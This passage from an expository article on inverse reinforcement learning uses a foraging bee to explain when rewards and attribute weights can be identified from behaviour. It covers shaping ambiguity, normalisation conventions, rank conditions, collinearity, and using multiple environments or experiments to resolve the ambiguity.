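| Stay at the hive | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.61 |
| Stay at the flower | −0.11 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Fly home | −2.30 | 7.70 | −1.30 |

In the middle column, flying out is worth −9.22 + 0.9 × 10 = −0.22 in total and staying at the hive is worth −1.61. The exponentials of these numbers are 0.80 and 0.20, as they should be. The last column is the first with 1 added to every entry, and adding a constant again doesn't change the behaviour.

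The sign of the reward for flying home depends on the column, but in every column a trip to the flower and straight back is worth 0.76 more than two steps of waiting at the hive. Two courses of action that start in the same state and end in the same state after the same number of steps always receive the same total bonus from shaping, so the difference in total reward between them is identifiable. We can't tell from behaviour how the reward is spread over the steps of the trip.

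In the model with 1,000 states and five actions, the five probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy provides 4,000 independent numbers for inferring 5,000 unknown rewards. The remaining 1,000 unknowns are the values of v, one for each state. Cao and colleagues attribute this ambiguity to the fact that an action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of what follows. They show that observing the expert under a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, can separate the two.

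A reward that depends only on the state has far fewer unknowns, but it can still be ambiguous. Suppose a bee always alternates between the hive and some patch. At γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward at the hive and subtracting 10 at every patch doesn't change the bee's best choices, because the changes cancel over each trip from the hive to a patch (9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0). The observer therefore can't tell how rewarding the hive is compared with the patches. Because of cases like this, Kang's guarantee that adversarial IRL (AIRL) recovers the true reward also requires the states to be suitably connected and the training to reach its exact equilibrium.

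The reward is even more ambiguous if it can depend on where the bee ends up. In the clover example, the patch held 10 units of nectar four times in five and nothing otherwise. The flight has an average reward of 8 if arriving at a full patch is worth 10 and arriving at an empty one is worth 0. The average is also 8 if a full patch is worth 7.5 and an empty one 10, even though the bee would then prefer an empty patch. Skalse and colleagues show that we cannot tell such rewards apart from the policy of an optimal or soft-optimal expert, because the bee chooses before it knows what it will find.

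### Why a perfect expert reveals less

The feasible set is larger for a strictly optimal expert than for a soft-optimal one. Its reward functions follow the same formula, except that a freely chosen penalty for each rejected action replaces −σ · log π(a | s). A soft-optimal expert's penalties can't be chosen freely because they are calculated from how often the expert makes each mistake.

At the hive, a bee that flies out 80 per cent of the time values flying log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more than staying, in units of σ. If an optimal bee always flies out, the advantage could be 0.01 or a million. Skalse and colleagues prove that the larger family of rewards remains possible even when we know all of an optimal expert's equally good actions. They also show that only the smaller family remains for a soft-optimal expert under both common definitions, whether the expert expects to act optimally in later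 steps or to keep making mistakes.

This extra information depends entirely on the exponential formula. If a bee's mistakes follow some other pattern, the observer can still take logarithms and get exact-looking differences, but they may not match the bee's actual differences.

### Places the bee never goes

So far we have assumed that the biologist knows the bee's policy in every state, but even unlimited film shows it only in the states the bee visits. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to episodes of fixed length and to continuous states and actions, such as a bee's position and heading. A soft-optimal expert's trajectories identify the reward only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes to the reward on a set of state-action pairs that the expert reaches with probability zero.

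A soft-optimal expert gives every available action some probability, so with finitely many states and actions it eventually reaches every state that can be reached from its starting states. The states it never visits are ones no policy could reach, and its behaviour doesn't constrain the rewards there. If a biologist films bees in a closed flight cage, for example, the reward for visiting a foxglove outside the cage can take any value.

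An optimal expert leaves the reward undetermined in more states, because it also avoids some states it could reach. According to Skalse and colleagues, rewards outside the visited states can vary almost without limit, as long as the rewards for the actions that lead there compensate. For example, a bee that never visits a distant orchard might value the blossom at 1,000, provided that the penalty for flying there is so large that the trip still isn't worthwhile.

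### Picking one reward by convention

To report a single reward, a researcher has to choose v. The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives R(s, a) = σ · log π(a | s). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this the myopic reward, because an agent that looked only at the immediate reward would still choose correctly. It fits the behaviour perfectly, but it is only the policy on a logarithmic scale, so a biologist learns no more from it than from copying the behaviour.

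Economists usually follow Magnac and Thesmar and fix the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action, most often at zero. Setting R to zero for the anchor in the formula above gives

v(s) = γ · E[v(s′)] − σ · log π(anchor | s),

where s′ is the state that follows the anchor action. This is one linear equation per state for one unknown per state, and it has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. With v known, the formula gives the reward of every other action.

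Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose v by least squares instead. Among all the rewards that explain the policy, they take the one with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often the expert visits it in the long run. Here are the results for the same bee, with "staying" and "flying" as two possible anchors:

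| Convention | Fly to the flower | Stay at the hive | Stay at the flower | Fly home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v = 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| Staying is worth 0 | 14.92 | 0 | 0 | −15.73 |
| Flying is worth 0 | 0 | −0.40 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Least squares | −0.89 | −1.36 | 0.25 | −1.03 |

All four rows predict the same flights with the same probabilities. In the second row, the bee loves flying out, hates flying home and doesn't care where it sits. In the third, it is indifferent to flying and likes the flower. In the last, it finds flying mildly unpleasant in both directions. The bee's behaviour supports this last row no better than the others, though it sounds the most natural. The reward for staying at the flower is small in this row partly because the bee spends 80 per cent of its steps doing that, and the method keeps rewards small where the expert spends its time.

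The anchor is a convention and provides no evidence about the expert. Kang calls it "a *normalization*, not a restriction", which is right for fitting, since every soft-optimal policy can be explained by some reward with that anchor. But a biologist who reads 14.92 as the bee's enjoyment of the outward flight is also assuming, without having observed it, that sitting at the hive and sitting at the flower are equally good.

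A convention gives the statistician a single target, so that the error in an estimated reward can be measured. Belomestny and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the least-squares reward as the record grows. If the candidate policies include the expert's and aren't too complex, the squared error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observed steps. They describe the least-squares step as choosing a representative of the compatible rewards. More film brings the estimate closer to that representative, which may be very different from the bee's own reward.

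We can learn something about the expert from an anchor when its value comes from outside the behavioural record. Kang gives the example of John Rust's model of bus maintenance, where the anchor is replacing the engine and the price of a new one is taken as given. Biologists have no equivalent for bees. They can measure the energy a bee burns while it sits at the hive, but converting joules into reward requires an assumption about the bee's currency, which is part of what they were trying to infer.

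## When can the weights of separate attributes be told apart?

If the reward can be any function of state and action, a soft-optimal bee's behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined. If the reward is a weighted sum of five attributes, only the five weights are unknown, and the policy usually contains far more action probabilities than that. The weights can still be impossible to tell apart, because thousands of choices can all depend on the same two or three combinations of weights.

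### The condition

Suppose that two sets of weights, w and w′, both explain the policy of a soft-optimal bee whose noise level σ we know. The two rewards can then differ only by potential shaping, so their difference has the form v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]. This difference is also a weighted sum of the attributes, with weights w − w′. The bee's policy therefore determines the weights unless some combination of the attributes, with weights that are not all zero, equals a shaping term. This happens if the attributes are linearly dependent, so that some such combination is zero everywhere (v = 0), or if a combination that is not zero everywhere cancels out over time as shaping does.

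Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put this in matrix form. Let Φ be a table with a row for every pair of state and action and a column for every attribute. Let E − γP be a table with the same rows and a column for every state. The column for state x holds the shaping term that results from setting v to 1 in x and to 0 elsewhere, so combinations of these columns give every possible shaping term. The expert's reward is unique if

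rank [Φ, E − γP] = rank Φ + rank (E − γP),

where the bracket places the two tables side by side, and the rank is the largest number of columns of which none is a weighted sum of the others. In words, the attributes and the shaping terms have no combination in common except zero. If the attributes are also linearly independent, only one set of weights gives that reward.

The result assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the expert's exact policy, and that the true reward really is a weighted sum of the listed attributes. It also assumes that the expert has a single best policy, which never rules out an action completely. A soft-optimal expert meets both conditions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show why the second matters with an expert who chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2. With an entropy bonus, it takes the better action 88 per cent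 of the time, and that frequency reveals the gap. If the expert instead pays a penalty based on the squares of the probabilities, it always takes the better action, and lowering the reward of the other one changes nothing. (Their theorem also covers experts who must respect safety limits, which add columns to the second table.)

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that the condition is also necessary if the weights can take any value. They give an equivalent test that is easier to picture. Behaviour gives no information about a combination of attributes if, in every state the bee reaches, all its actions lead to the same expected total of that combination. The test's result doesn't depend on the true weights, so a biologist can check a list of attributes before filming any trips.

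The hive-and-flower problem is small enough to check by hand. Let the attributes be nectar, which the bee gets by staying at the flower, and flight, which counts each journey in either direction. With γ = 0.9, the two tables side by side are:

| Action | Nectar | Flight | Shaping, hive | Shaping, flower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fly to the flower | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Stay at the hive | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
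| Stay at the flower | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Fly home | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

For a shaping term to match a combination of nectar and flight, it must be zero for staying at the hive, so v(hive) = 0. It must also be the same for both flights, so −0.9 · v(flower) = v(flower), which makes v(flower) zero too. Only the zero shaping term matches, so the condition holds. The behaviour of the bee that flew out 80 per cent of the time and stayed at the flower 90 per cent of the time fitted infinitely many rewards, but with these two attributes it fits exactly one pair of weights, 1.61 for nectar and 0.40 for flight. The pair is unique because the choice of attributes sets the reward for staying at the hive to zero and gives both flights the same penalty. The film doesn't confirm either assumption.

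### Distance and flight time

A bee flying at 6 m/s in still air covers 0.36 km a minute, so a penalty of 0.36 per minute is equivalent to a penalty of 1 per kilometre. If the weights on flight time and distance are w_t and w_d, each minute in the air adds w_t + 0.36 · w_d to the reward. Only this sum affects what the bee does, so recording more of these flights cannot determine the two weights separately.

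A headwind or tailwind of 2 m/s separates flight time from distance on each leg of a trip. If the bee keeps its airspeed at 6 m/s, a kilometre takes 4.17 minutes against the wind and 2.08 minutes with it, compared with 2.78 in still air. But if every patch lies directly upwind or downwind of the hive, each round trip has as many kilometres against the wind as with it, so a trip to any patch averages 3.125 minutes per kilometre. The two columns of Φ are now linearly independent, but flight time minus 3.125 times distance is a shaping term that sums to zero over each round trip. Without discounting, the bee's choices therefore depend only on w_d + 3.125 · w_t.

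Comparing a patch directly upwind with one at a right angle to the wind separates the weight on time from the weight on distance, although the time per kilometre differs by only 6 per cent between the two. A bee flying to the second patch has to head slightly into the wind, which lowers its ground speed to 5.66 m/s, so it needs 2.95 minutes per kilometre.

The wind also brings in another attribute. Suppose that the bee minds wind exposure, measured as wind speed times minutes in the air. In a steady wind of 2 m/s, every minute of flight adds two units of exposure, so flight time and exposure now share a combined weight, w_t + 2w_e. Still days would separate them again, if the bee's weights are the same on both kinds of day. (In field recordings, wind can be entangled with nectar too.)

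### Attributes that cancel

Net movement away from the hive is the plainest example of an attribute that cancels out. It counts each kilometre outwards as +1 and each kilometre back as −1, so it sums to zero on every round trip if rewards are not discounted. A bee would therefore visit the same patches whether it loved or hated moving away from the hive.

If two attributes are always equal, their weights can't be told apart, even when each attribute is sensible on its own. For example, a biologist might want separate weights for outbound and homeward kilometres, because a bee carries its load on the way home. But on direct trips the two distances are always equal, so only the sum of their weights affects the choice of patch. The same problem arises with metres climbed and metres descended, and with nectar drunk and nectar unloaded, as long as every bee gets home.

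Discounting makes the cancellation inexact. If the bee flies a kilometre out now and a kilometre back two steps later, its discounted net movement is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 km at γ = 0.9 and 0.02 km at γ = 0.99. The condition then holds and a program will return a weight, but that weight depends almost entirely on the assumed discount factor, which the biologist has usually not measured.

### Attributes that never vary

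*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a soft-optimal policy depends only on the differences between action values within each state. Adding the same amount to the value of every action in a state therefore leaves the policy unchanged. Without patch D in the four-patch example, every trip would carry the same predator risk, and the observed choices would be consistent with any weight on that risk.

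Weather is a common example of a variable that a bee can't change. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a variable exogenous if it evolves independently of the agent's actions and of the other variables. They prove that when the state includes one, an unrestricted reward is not identifiable from any number of experts. Restricting the reward to a short list of attributes reduces the problem. Over a period of fixed length, the weight of air temperature alone is still not identifiable, but the weight of minutes flown in the cold may be, because the bee can choose to fly less when it is cold.

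Attributes that vary can also add up to something that doesn't. Suppose the biologist adds a third attribute to the hive-and-flower problem, which counts the steps the bee spends waiting at the hive. Every step is now spent feeding, flying or waiting, so the three attributes always sum to 1, and a constant is a shaping term when the process never ends. These three bees behave identically:

| | Feeding | Flying | Waiting |
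| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bee that is indifferent to waiting | 1.61 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Bee that is indifferent to flying | 1.21 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Bee that likes all three | 2.61 | 1.40 | 1 |

The weights on feeding and flying were unique before the addition, but now only the differences between weights are, so even the ratio of the feeding weight to the flying weight is ambiguous. Any study that divides an animal's day into a complete set of activities has to leave one of them out or fix its weight by convention.

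### Too few alternatives

When a soft-optimal bee chooses among complete trips, its choice frequencies give one equation for each patch other than A:

log (P(i) / P(A)) = w · (f(i) − f(A)),

where f(i) lists the attributes of patch i and σ is 1. Four patches therefore give three log-odds, and there are five weights to find. These two bees satisfy the same three equations:

| | Sugar | Minutes | Kilometres | Wind exposure | Predator risk |
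| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bee that minds time | 1 | −1.1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Bee that minds distance | 0.5 | −0.1 | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |

The two bees visit the four patches in the same proportions. The first would give up 1.1 mg of sugar to save a minute and nothing to save a kilometre. The second would give up 0.2 mg to save a minute and 6 mg to save a kilometre. The signs of the weights are all plausible, so we could not use common sense to rule out either set, and a perfect record of a million trips would fit both equally well.

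One more patch could separate them. Suppose it matched A on every attribute, including the minutes, except that its route was 2 km longer. The first bee would visit it as often as A, and the second about one four-hundredth as often. To identify all five weights, we need at least six patches whose differences point in five independent directions. A patch halfway between A and B on every attribute adds no information, because its log-odds against A are always half those of B.

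Decisions during a trip add equations. For sequences of choices in general, Rawat and Rust state that the number of unknown parameters must be less than |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. Five weights are well within that limit in any realistic model of a meadow. If the weights are still hard to tell apart with a full model of the trip, it is more likely because the alternatives all differ in the same few ways than because there are too few of them.

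### Attributes that are almost the same

Distance and flight time are rarely exactly proportional in a real meadow, so the rank condition will usually hold. But the condition assumes unlimited data. With a limited number of trips, the weights of two nearly proportional attributes are almost as hard to tell apart as those of two exactly proportional ones.

We can calculate the effect from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data depends on the weights. For a single choice, the gradient of log P(i) with respect to the weights is f(i) − f̄, as in maximum-entropy fitting, where f̄ is the average of the attributes under the bee's choice probabilities. The Fisher information is the average of (f(i) − f̄)(f(i) − f̄)ᵀ, which is the covariance matrix C of the attributes across the patches, with each patch weighted by how often the bee visits it. After n independent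 choices, the covariance of the maximum-likelihood weights is approximately C⁻¹/n.

Take two attributes with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation ρ. The determinant of C is s₁²s₂²(1 − ρ²), and inverting the matrix gives

variance of the first weight ≈ 1 / (n · s₁² · (1 − ρ²)).

Compared with uncorrelated attributes, the variance is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). The last column below assumes that s₁ = 1:

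| Correlation | Factor for the variance | Standard error after 100 trips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 0.23 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.71 |

If the true weight is −1 and the attributes have a correlation of 0.99, a hundred trips give a 95 per cent interval from about −2.4 to 0.4, so even the sign is uncertain. It would take about 5,000 trips to match the precision that a hundred trips give when the attributes are uncorrelated.

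The two weights are even harder to tell apart in the crosswind example. Suppose there are patches 1, 2 and 3 km from the hive in each of two directions, directly upwind and at right angles to the wind, and the bee visits all six equally often. The correlation between distance and flight time is then 0.997, and the variance of each estimated weight is about 166 times what it would be without the correlation. So although the wind makes it possible in theory to separate the two weights, doing so is still very difficult in practice.

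The sum of the two weights can still be estimated precisely, even when their difference cannot. If both attributes have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, the variance of the estimated sum is 1.03/n, while that of the estimated difference is 40/n. The biologist therefore learns precisely how much the bee minds long trips, but very little about whether it minds the minutes or the kilometres. If the estimate of one weight is too high, the estimate of the other will tend to be too low.

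For whole sequences of choices, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive the same kind of matrix, but replace each attribute with how much an action changes that attribute's expected total, and sum over the steps of the trip. They also find that randomness in the environment makes the estimated weights noisier. The usual method matches the observed attribute totals, which depend partly on luck, such as arriving at a patch that another insect has just emptied. Fitting the bee's choice probabilities directly avoids this noise but makes the optimisation problem non-convex, so the best weights can be hard to find.

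A numerical rank check does not detect near-collinearity. Rolland and colleagues point out that rank is very sensitive to small perturbations, so checking it on estimated transition probabilities can mislead. For example, if a tracker records flight times with small errors, two attributes that are truly proportional will look independent and pass the check. The standard errors of the weights are a better guide.

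### Longer lists

Adding an attribute can only make these problems worse. A new column in Φ may complete a combination that cancels or stays constant, as waiting did above, but it can't remove an existing one, because the new attribute can always have a weight of zero. It also adds an unknown weight without adding an equation. Rolland and colleagues write that the reward is easier to identify when the set of features is smaller.

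Precision falls in the same way. With more than two attributes, the variance of an attribute's estimated weight is multiplied by 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of that attribute's variation across the options that a weighted sum of the other attributes can predict. Adding an attribute to the list never lowers R². R² can be high even when no two attributes are strongly correlated. For example, flight time may be only loosely related to distance, to wind and to the mass of the load, and still be almost fully predictable from all three together.

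Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested a longer list of attributes in their 2023 paper, using a grid of 36 cells where an agent moves in four directions and goes astray a tenth of the time. The expert received a reward in two cells and had to limit its time in each of two marked areas to 2 per cent. The rank condition held for a learner with 20 attributes, one for each cell on the edge of the grid, but not for a learner with 36, one for every cell. Attributes for every cell can reproduce a constant, as well as a penalty for being in the marked areas, which is hard to distinguish from a limit on time spent there.

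Both learners saw the expert's exact behaviour, so neither lacked data. The learner with the short list of 20 attributes recovered the reward almost perfectly, while the one with the long list got it slightly wrong. Both imitated the expert closely under the original limits. When the researchers lifted the limits, the total difference between the learner's and the expert's state-action frequencies was about 0.0000001 with the short list and 0.02 with the long one. The short list included the cells that carried the reward, an advantage that a biologist can't count on.

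### Attributes left off the list

If the list of attributes omits something the bee cares about, the weights can be unique but belong to the wrong reward. If the biologist in the four-patch example lists only sugar, minutes and risk, the three log-odds give three equations for three weights, with exactly one solution. When the filmed bee is the one that minds distance, that solution is 1 for sugar, −1.1 for a minute and −2 for risk, which are the weights of the bee that minds time. The biologist would report that the bee gives up 1.1 mg of sugar to save a minute, when the true figure is 0.2 mg. Leaving out distance also doubles the weight on sugar. Because the wrong weights fit the data perfectly, the biologist can't detect the mistake from the data.

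If distance is left out in still air, the fitted weight on flight time becomes w_t + 0.36 · w_d, because the bee flies 0.36 km each minute. With a wind of 2 m/s and patches upwind and downwind, the bee covers only 0.32 km per minute on average, and the fitted weight becomes w_t + 0.32 · w_d. A bee that dislikes distance would therefore seem to mind flight time a little less on windy days, even though its preferences had not changed.

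Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), who study human travel, warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a flexible reward can also absorb things that are not attributes, including observation errors and the effects of alternatives that were never available. For instance, if a tracker loses bees in tall grass, the record will contain few visits there, and the fitted weights will make the bees appear to dislike whatever the grassy patches have in common.

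A modeller can keep the five interpretable attributes and add a neural network to learn whatever else matters. But if the network receives the same information as the attributes, it can offset any change in their weights. For example, if the weight on flight time falls by 1 and the network adds 1 per minute of flight, the total reward stays the same. In terms of the rank condition, the network adds columns that already contain the attributes. The weights then depend on how the modeller restricts or penalises the network. Tran and colleagues recommend hybrid models of this general kind for travel, but with the trade-offs of interest kept explicit and the reward normalised.

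### Rewards that are not weighted sums

If the true reward is not a weighted sum of the attributes, the modeller can add their squares and products, but with five attributes this raises the number of weights from 5 to 20. To identify them all from a bee's choices among complete trips, the modeller would need at least 21 suitably different patches. Many of the new attributes would also be strongly correlated with the old ones, as squared flight time is with flight time.

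Some preferences can't be written as a sum over the steps of a trip. A bee might accept any flight of up to half an hour and refuse anything longer. Tran and colleagues list such route-level attributes, along with habits and memory, among the things that violate the assumption that only the current state matters. The modeller can fix this by including the minutes already flown in the state, but the model then has many more states.

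If the modeller fits a plain weighted sum anyway, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantees still apply. If the rank condition holds, the estimates converge to the weights whose predicted trajectories are closest to the expert's, even when no weights reproduce them exactly. Which weights are closest depends on the conditions the bee met during filming. If a minute is equivalent to losing 0.5 mg of sugar in calm weather and 1.5 mg in a gale, the fitted value will usually lie between the two, closer to 0.5 after a calm summer and closer to 1.5 after a stormy one. With enough film, the standard error will be tiny in both cases.

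## How much do new environments and further experts help?

More film of the same meadow cannot separate the weights if the patches all differ in the same few ways. In the four-patch example, B is quicker, nearer and calmer than A, while C is slower, farther and windier. A bee would therefore prefer A to C whether it dislikes long flight times, long distances or wind. To find out which of the three it dislikes, a biologist has to offer it a patch where they do not all get better or worse together.

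### Two more patches

Suppose the biologist sets up a new patch E (not the halfway patch that had this letter earlier) and lets the bee choose between E and A. Both hold 30 mg of sugar and are equally safe. The trip to E takes 15 minutes instead of 20 and has a wind exposure of 2 instead of 4, but it is 3 km long instead of 2. On another day the bee chooses between A and a patch G, which also has 30 mg of sugar and the same risk. That trip takes 15 minutes and covers 2 km, with a wind exposure of 6. The three bees that all flew to A before now value the patches as follows:

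| Bee | A | E | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minds time | 6.0 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Minds distance | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Minds wind | 20 | 24 | 16 |

When offered E, the bee that minds distance stays with A, and the other two switch to E. When offered G, the bee that minds time switches to G, and the one that minds wind stays with A. So these two choices are enough to tell the three bees apart.

Mixtures of the three are harder to exclude. If the bee takes both E and G, its costs must satisfy 5t + 2w ≥ d and 5t ≥ 2w, as well as the earlier conditions. If no cost is negative, a minute then costs the bee between 0.19 and 1.25 mg of sugar, whereas previously it could have cost nothing. The maximum cost falls from 10 to 3.9 mg for a kilometre and from 3.3 to 1.6 mg for a point of wind.

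With patches E and G added, a soft-optimal bee's choice frequencies determine all five weights in units of its noise. Patches A to D gave three equations for the five weights. E and G add two more, and all five equations are independent. The two bees in the previous section that visited A to D in identical proportions would now be easy to distinguish, because given a choice between A and E, one would take E 99.6 per cent of the time and the other 7.6 per cent.

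### Titration

An optimal bee still reveals only inequalities, but a biologist who can adjust the patches can make those inequalities very tight. The method resembles titration in chemistry: vary the amount of nectar on offer until the bee switches. Suppose a quick patch matches A in everything except that the trip is 10 minutes shorter and the sugar is adjustable. An optimal bee takes the quick patch if 10 minutes are worth more to it than the missing sugar. The biologist starts from the range of 0 to 1.25 mg per minute and always tests the midpoint. For a bee with a true cost of 1.1 mg per minute, the first four choices are:

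| Sugar in the quick patch | The bee takes | Cost of a minute lies between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23.8 mg | The quick patch | 0.63 and 1.25 mg |
| 20.6 mg | The quick patch | 0.94 and 1.25 mg |
| 19.1 mg | The quick patch | 1.09 and 1.25 mg |
| 18.3 mg | A | 1.09 and 1.17 mg |

Each choice halves the range, so ten choices narrow it by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. Distance, wind and risk each need their own series of choices. For risk there is no upper limit to start from, so the biologist would first have to keep making a safer patch worse in other ways until the bee stopped choosing it.

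The search is slower with real bees, whose choices are noisy. By the fourth choice, the two patches differ in value by only 0.72 mg, and a soft-optimal bee with a noise level of 1 mg would take the worse one about a third of the time. A search that treats every choice as final can then discard the half of the range that contains the true cost. The biologist has to repeat each offer or fit the soft-optimal formula to all the choices at once. Making the trips differ by more minutes also helps, because an error of 1 mg is then spread over more minutes.

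### A learner who designs the environments

The same idea works for whole decision processes. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied a learner that chooses the environments in which it observes an optimal expert. They separate two sources of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability arises when different rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment. Experimental unidentifiability arises when they do so in the environments observed so far but not in all environments, and further experiments can remove it.

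For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that two rewards are equivalent in every environment only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. No experiment can rule out a constant reward either. New environments can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, because a shaping term that depends only on the state or action is calculated from one meadow's transition probabilities and generally stops cancelling when those probabilities change.

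If the learner can create any transitions, two rounds of bisection recover the reward. The first round finds the best and worst states. The learner pairs up the states and, in each pair, lets the expert either stay or move to the other state. The expert's choice shows which state has the higher reward. One environment can hold all the pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates.

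In the second round, the expert in each remaining state chooses between staying there permanently and taking a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α or the best with probability 1 − α. The learner adjusts α until the expert is indifferent. If that happens at α = 0.3, the state's reward lies 70 per cent of the way from the worst state's reward to the best's. The learner can again test every state at once in a single environment.

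The number of environments therefore grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. With 1,000 states, it takes about ten environments to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and ten more to place the others to within a thousandth of the range. But a biologist can't move a bee between states at will, and the bee would also have to know the odds of every gamble.

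Amin and Singh also consider a learner limited to a given collection of environments. Their algorithm picks the environment guaranteed to remove the largest volume of feasible rewards, observes the expert there, and repeats. They prove that this rule comes close to the best possible plan with only a logarithmic factor more environments.

They tested it on a grid of 100 cells where the learner could change how the agent moved only by building walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and settings they tried left an error of more than 5 in some cell. After 25 mazes chosen by the algorithm, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. The algorithm needed only 16 mazes to reach 0.97. The learner was given the agent's full policy in each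 maze, which is more information than a film of a few trips would provide.

Larian and colleagues found a similar advantage for a teacher who knows the reward and selects environments to convey it. On a set of small grids with different layouts, their method used demonstrations from four or five layouts on average, and the learner then behaved optimally in layouts it hadn't seen. With the same number of demonstrations drawn at random across layouts, the learner made serious mistakes.

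### Tasks that someone else chooses

A learner often cannot choose its environments. Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), imagine a machine that acts for a person in one task after another. In each task the person wants to maximise the sum of two rewards: a known one for the task, such as parking the car, and an unknown one that stays the same across tasks, such as consideration for other drivers. If the machine does noticeably worse than the person would have, this counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour.

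If the machine can choose the tasks, about log(1/ε) demonstrations are enough, regardless of the number of states. The machine adds a known bonus to each state, checks whether the person now prefers that state to a reference state, and adjusts the bonus by bisection. It does this for all states in parallel. This is the same titration method as before, with the bonus in place of the nectar. Because the bonus has known units, it also determines the scale of the unknown reward, which behaviour alone does not determine.

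If someone else picks the tasks, the machine may never learn the reward. The same task could come up every day, and after one demonstration the machine would simply copy it. Amin and colleagues therefore limit the number of mistakes instead. Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) containing all the weights that are still possible, and acts on the weights at its centre. After a mistake, the demonstrated behaviour must score higher than the machine's own, which rules out about half of the ellipsoid. The algorithm then draws the smallest new ellipsoid around what remains. With d unknown weights, each mistake shrinks the volume by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))), while a small region around the true weights always survives. The shrinking therefore has to stop, after at most

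2d(d + 1) · log(4√d/ε)

mistakes. For five attributes and ε = 0.1, with weights between −1 and 1 and suitably scaled attribute totals, that is about 270 mistakes over any number of tasks. No algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes proportional to d · log(1/ε) in the worst case, so every added attribute has a price here too.

The guarantee also holds for single trajectories, but the person has to demonstrate from the state where the machine went wrong, because a new trajectory from the start might never pass through that state.

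### When two environments are enough

These bounds all assume an optimal expert, whose choices give only inequalities that the reward must satisfy. A soft-optimal expert's choice frequencies give equations. Cao and colleagues prove that observing such an expert under a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, can then determine the reward up to a constant.

In the hive-and-flower example, the bee flew out 80 per cent of the time and stayed at the flower 90 per cent of the time at γ = 0.9. Two reward functions that explained this behaviour gave an outward flight rewards of −0.22 (with v = 0 in both states) and −9.22 (with v = 10 at the flower). If γ falls to 0.5, the bee behaves exactly as before under the first reward function. Under the second, it flies out only 5 per cent of the time and stays at the flower 11 per cent of the time, because it now heavily discounts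 the later rewards that made flying out worthwhile.

An experimenter can't set a bee's discount factor γ directly, but could end trips at random with probability q at each step. This has the same effect as multiplying γ by 1 − q, provided that the bee has learned the risk and that ending the trip is worth nothing to it. Observing two bees with the same reward but different discount factors would also provide a difference in discount factor. A second bee with the same reward and discount factor in the same meadow only makes the estimated frequencies more precise.

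Rolland and colleagues turned the condition into a test that a computer can run. A difference between two rewards stays hidden in both environments only if it is a shaping term in each. Let D₁ and D₂ be the tables of shaping terms (E − γP in the earlier rank condition) for the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

rank [D₁, D₂] = 2|S| − 1.

Together the two tables have 2|S| columns, but their rank can be at most 2|S| − 1 because a constant is a shaping term in both. The required rank is therefore 3 for the hive and the flower. A second discount factor gives this rank, and so does a gust that turns back one outward flight in five. Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 in all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions. The same test extends to more than two environments.

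Two environments that pass the test can still give unreliable estimates if they are nearly alike. In the gust example, the difference in value between the flower and the hive equals a combination of observed log-frequencies divided by 0.9q, where q is the share of outward flights that the gust turns back. This division multiplies errors in the combination by 5.6 at q = 0.2 and by 111 at q = 0.01, although the rank is still 3. Cao and colleagues recommend measuring how strongly the equations magnify errors by the ratio of the largest to the second-smallest singular value of the system.

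Estimating transition probabilities from film introduces further errors. As a safety margin, Rolland and colleagues require the second-smallest singular value of the estimated table to exceed ε · √(2|A|) · γ, where |A| is the number of actions, ε the largest error in any transition matrix and γ the larger discount factor. With five actions and γ = 0.9, the singular value has to be at least 2.85 times ε. Halving ε takes roughly four times as many observations.

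For a reward that is a weighted sum of k attributes, the attribute table is added as a further block, and the required total rank is 2|S| + k, or one less if some combination of the attributes is constant. A second environment can help with the bee whose patches all lie directly upwind or downwind. In a wind of 2 m/s, its choices depend only on w_d + 3.125 · w_t, and on a still day they depend on w_d + 2.78 · w_t. If the bee doesn't mind wind for its own sake, the two days together determine both weights.

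### Variables that no action affects

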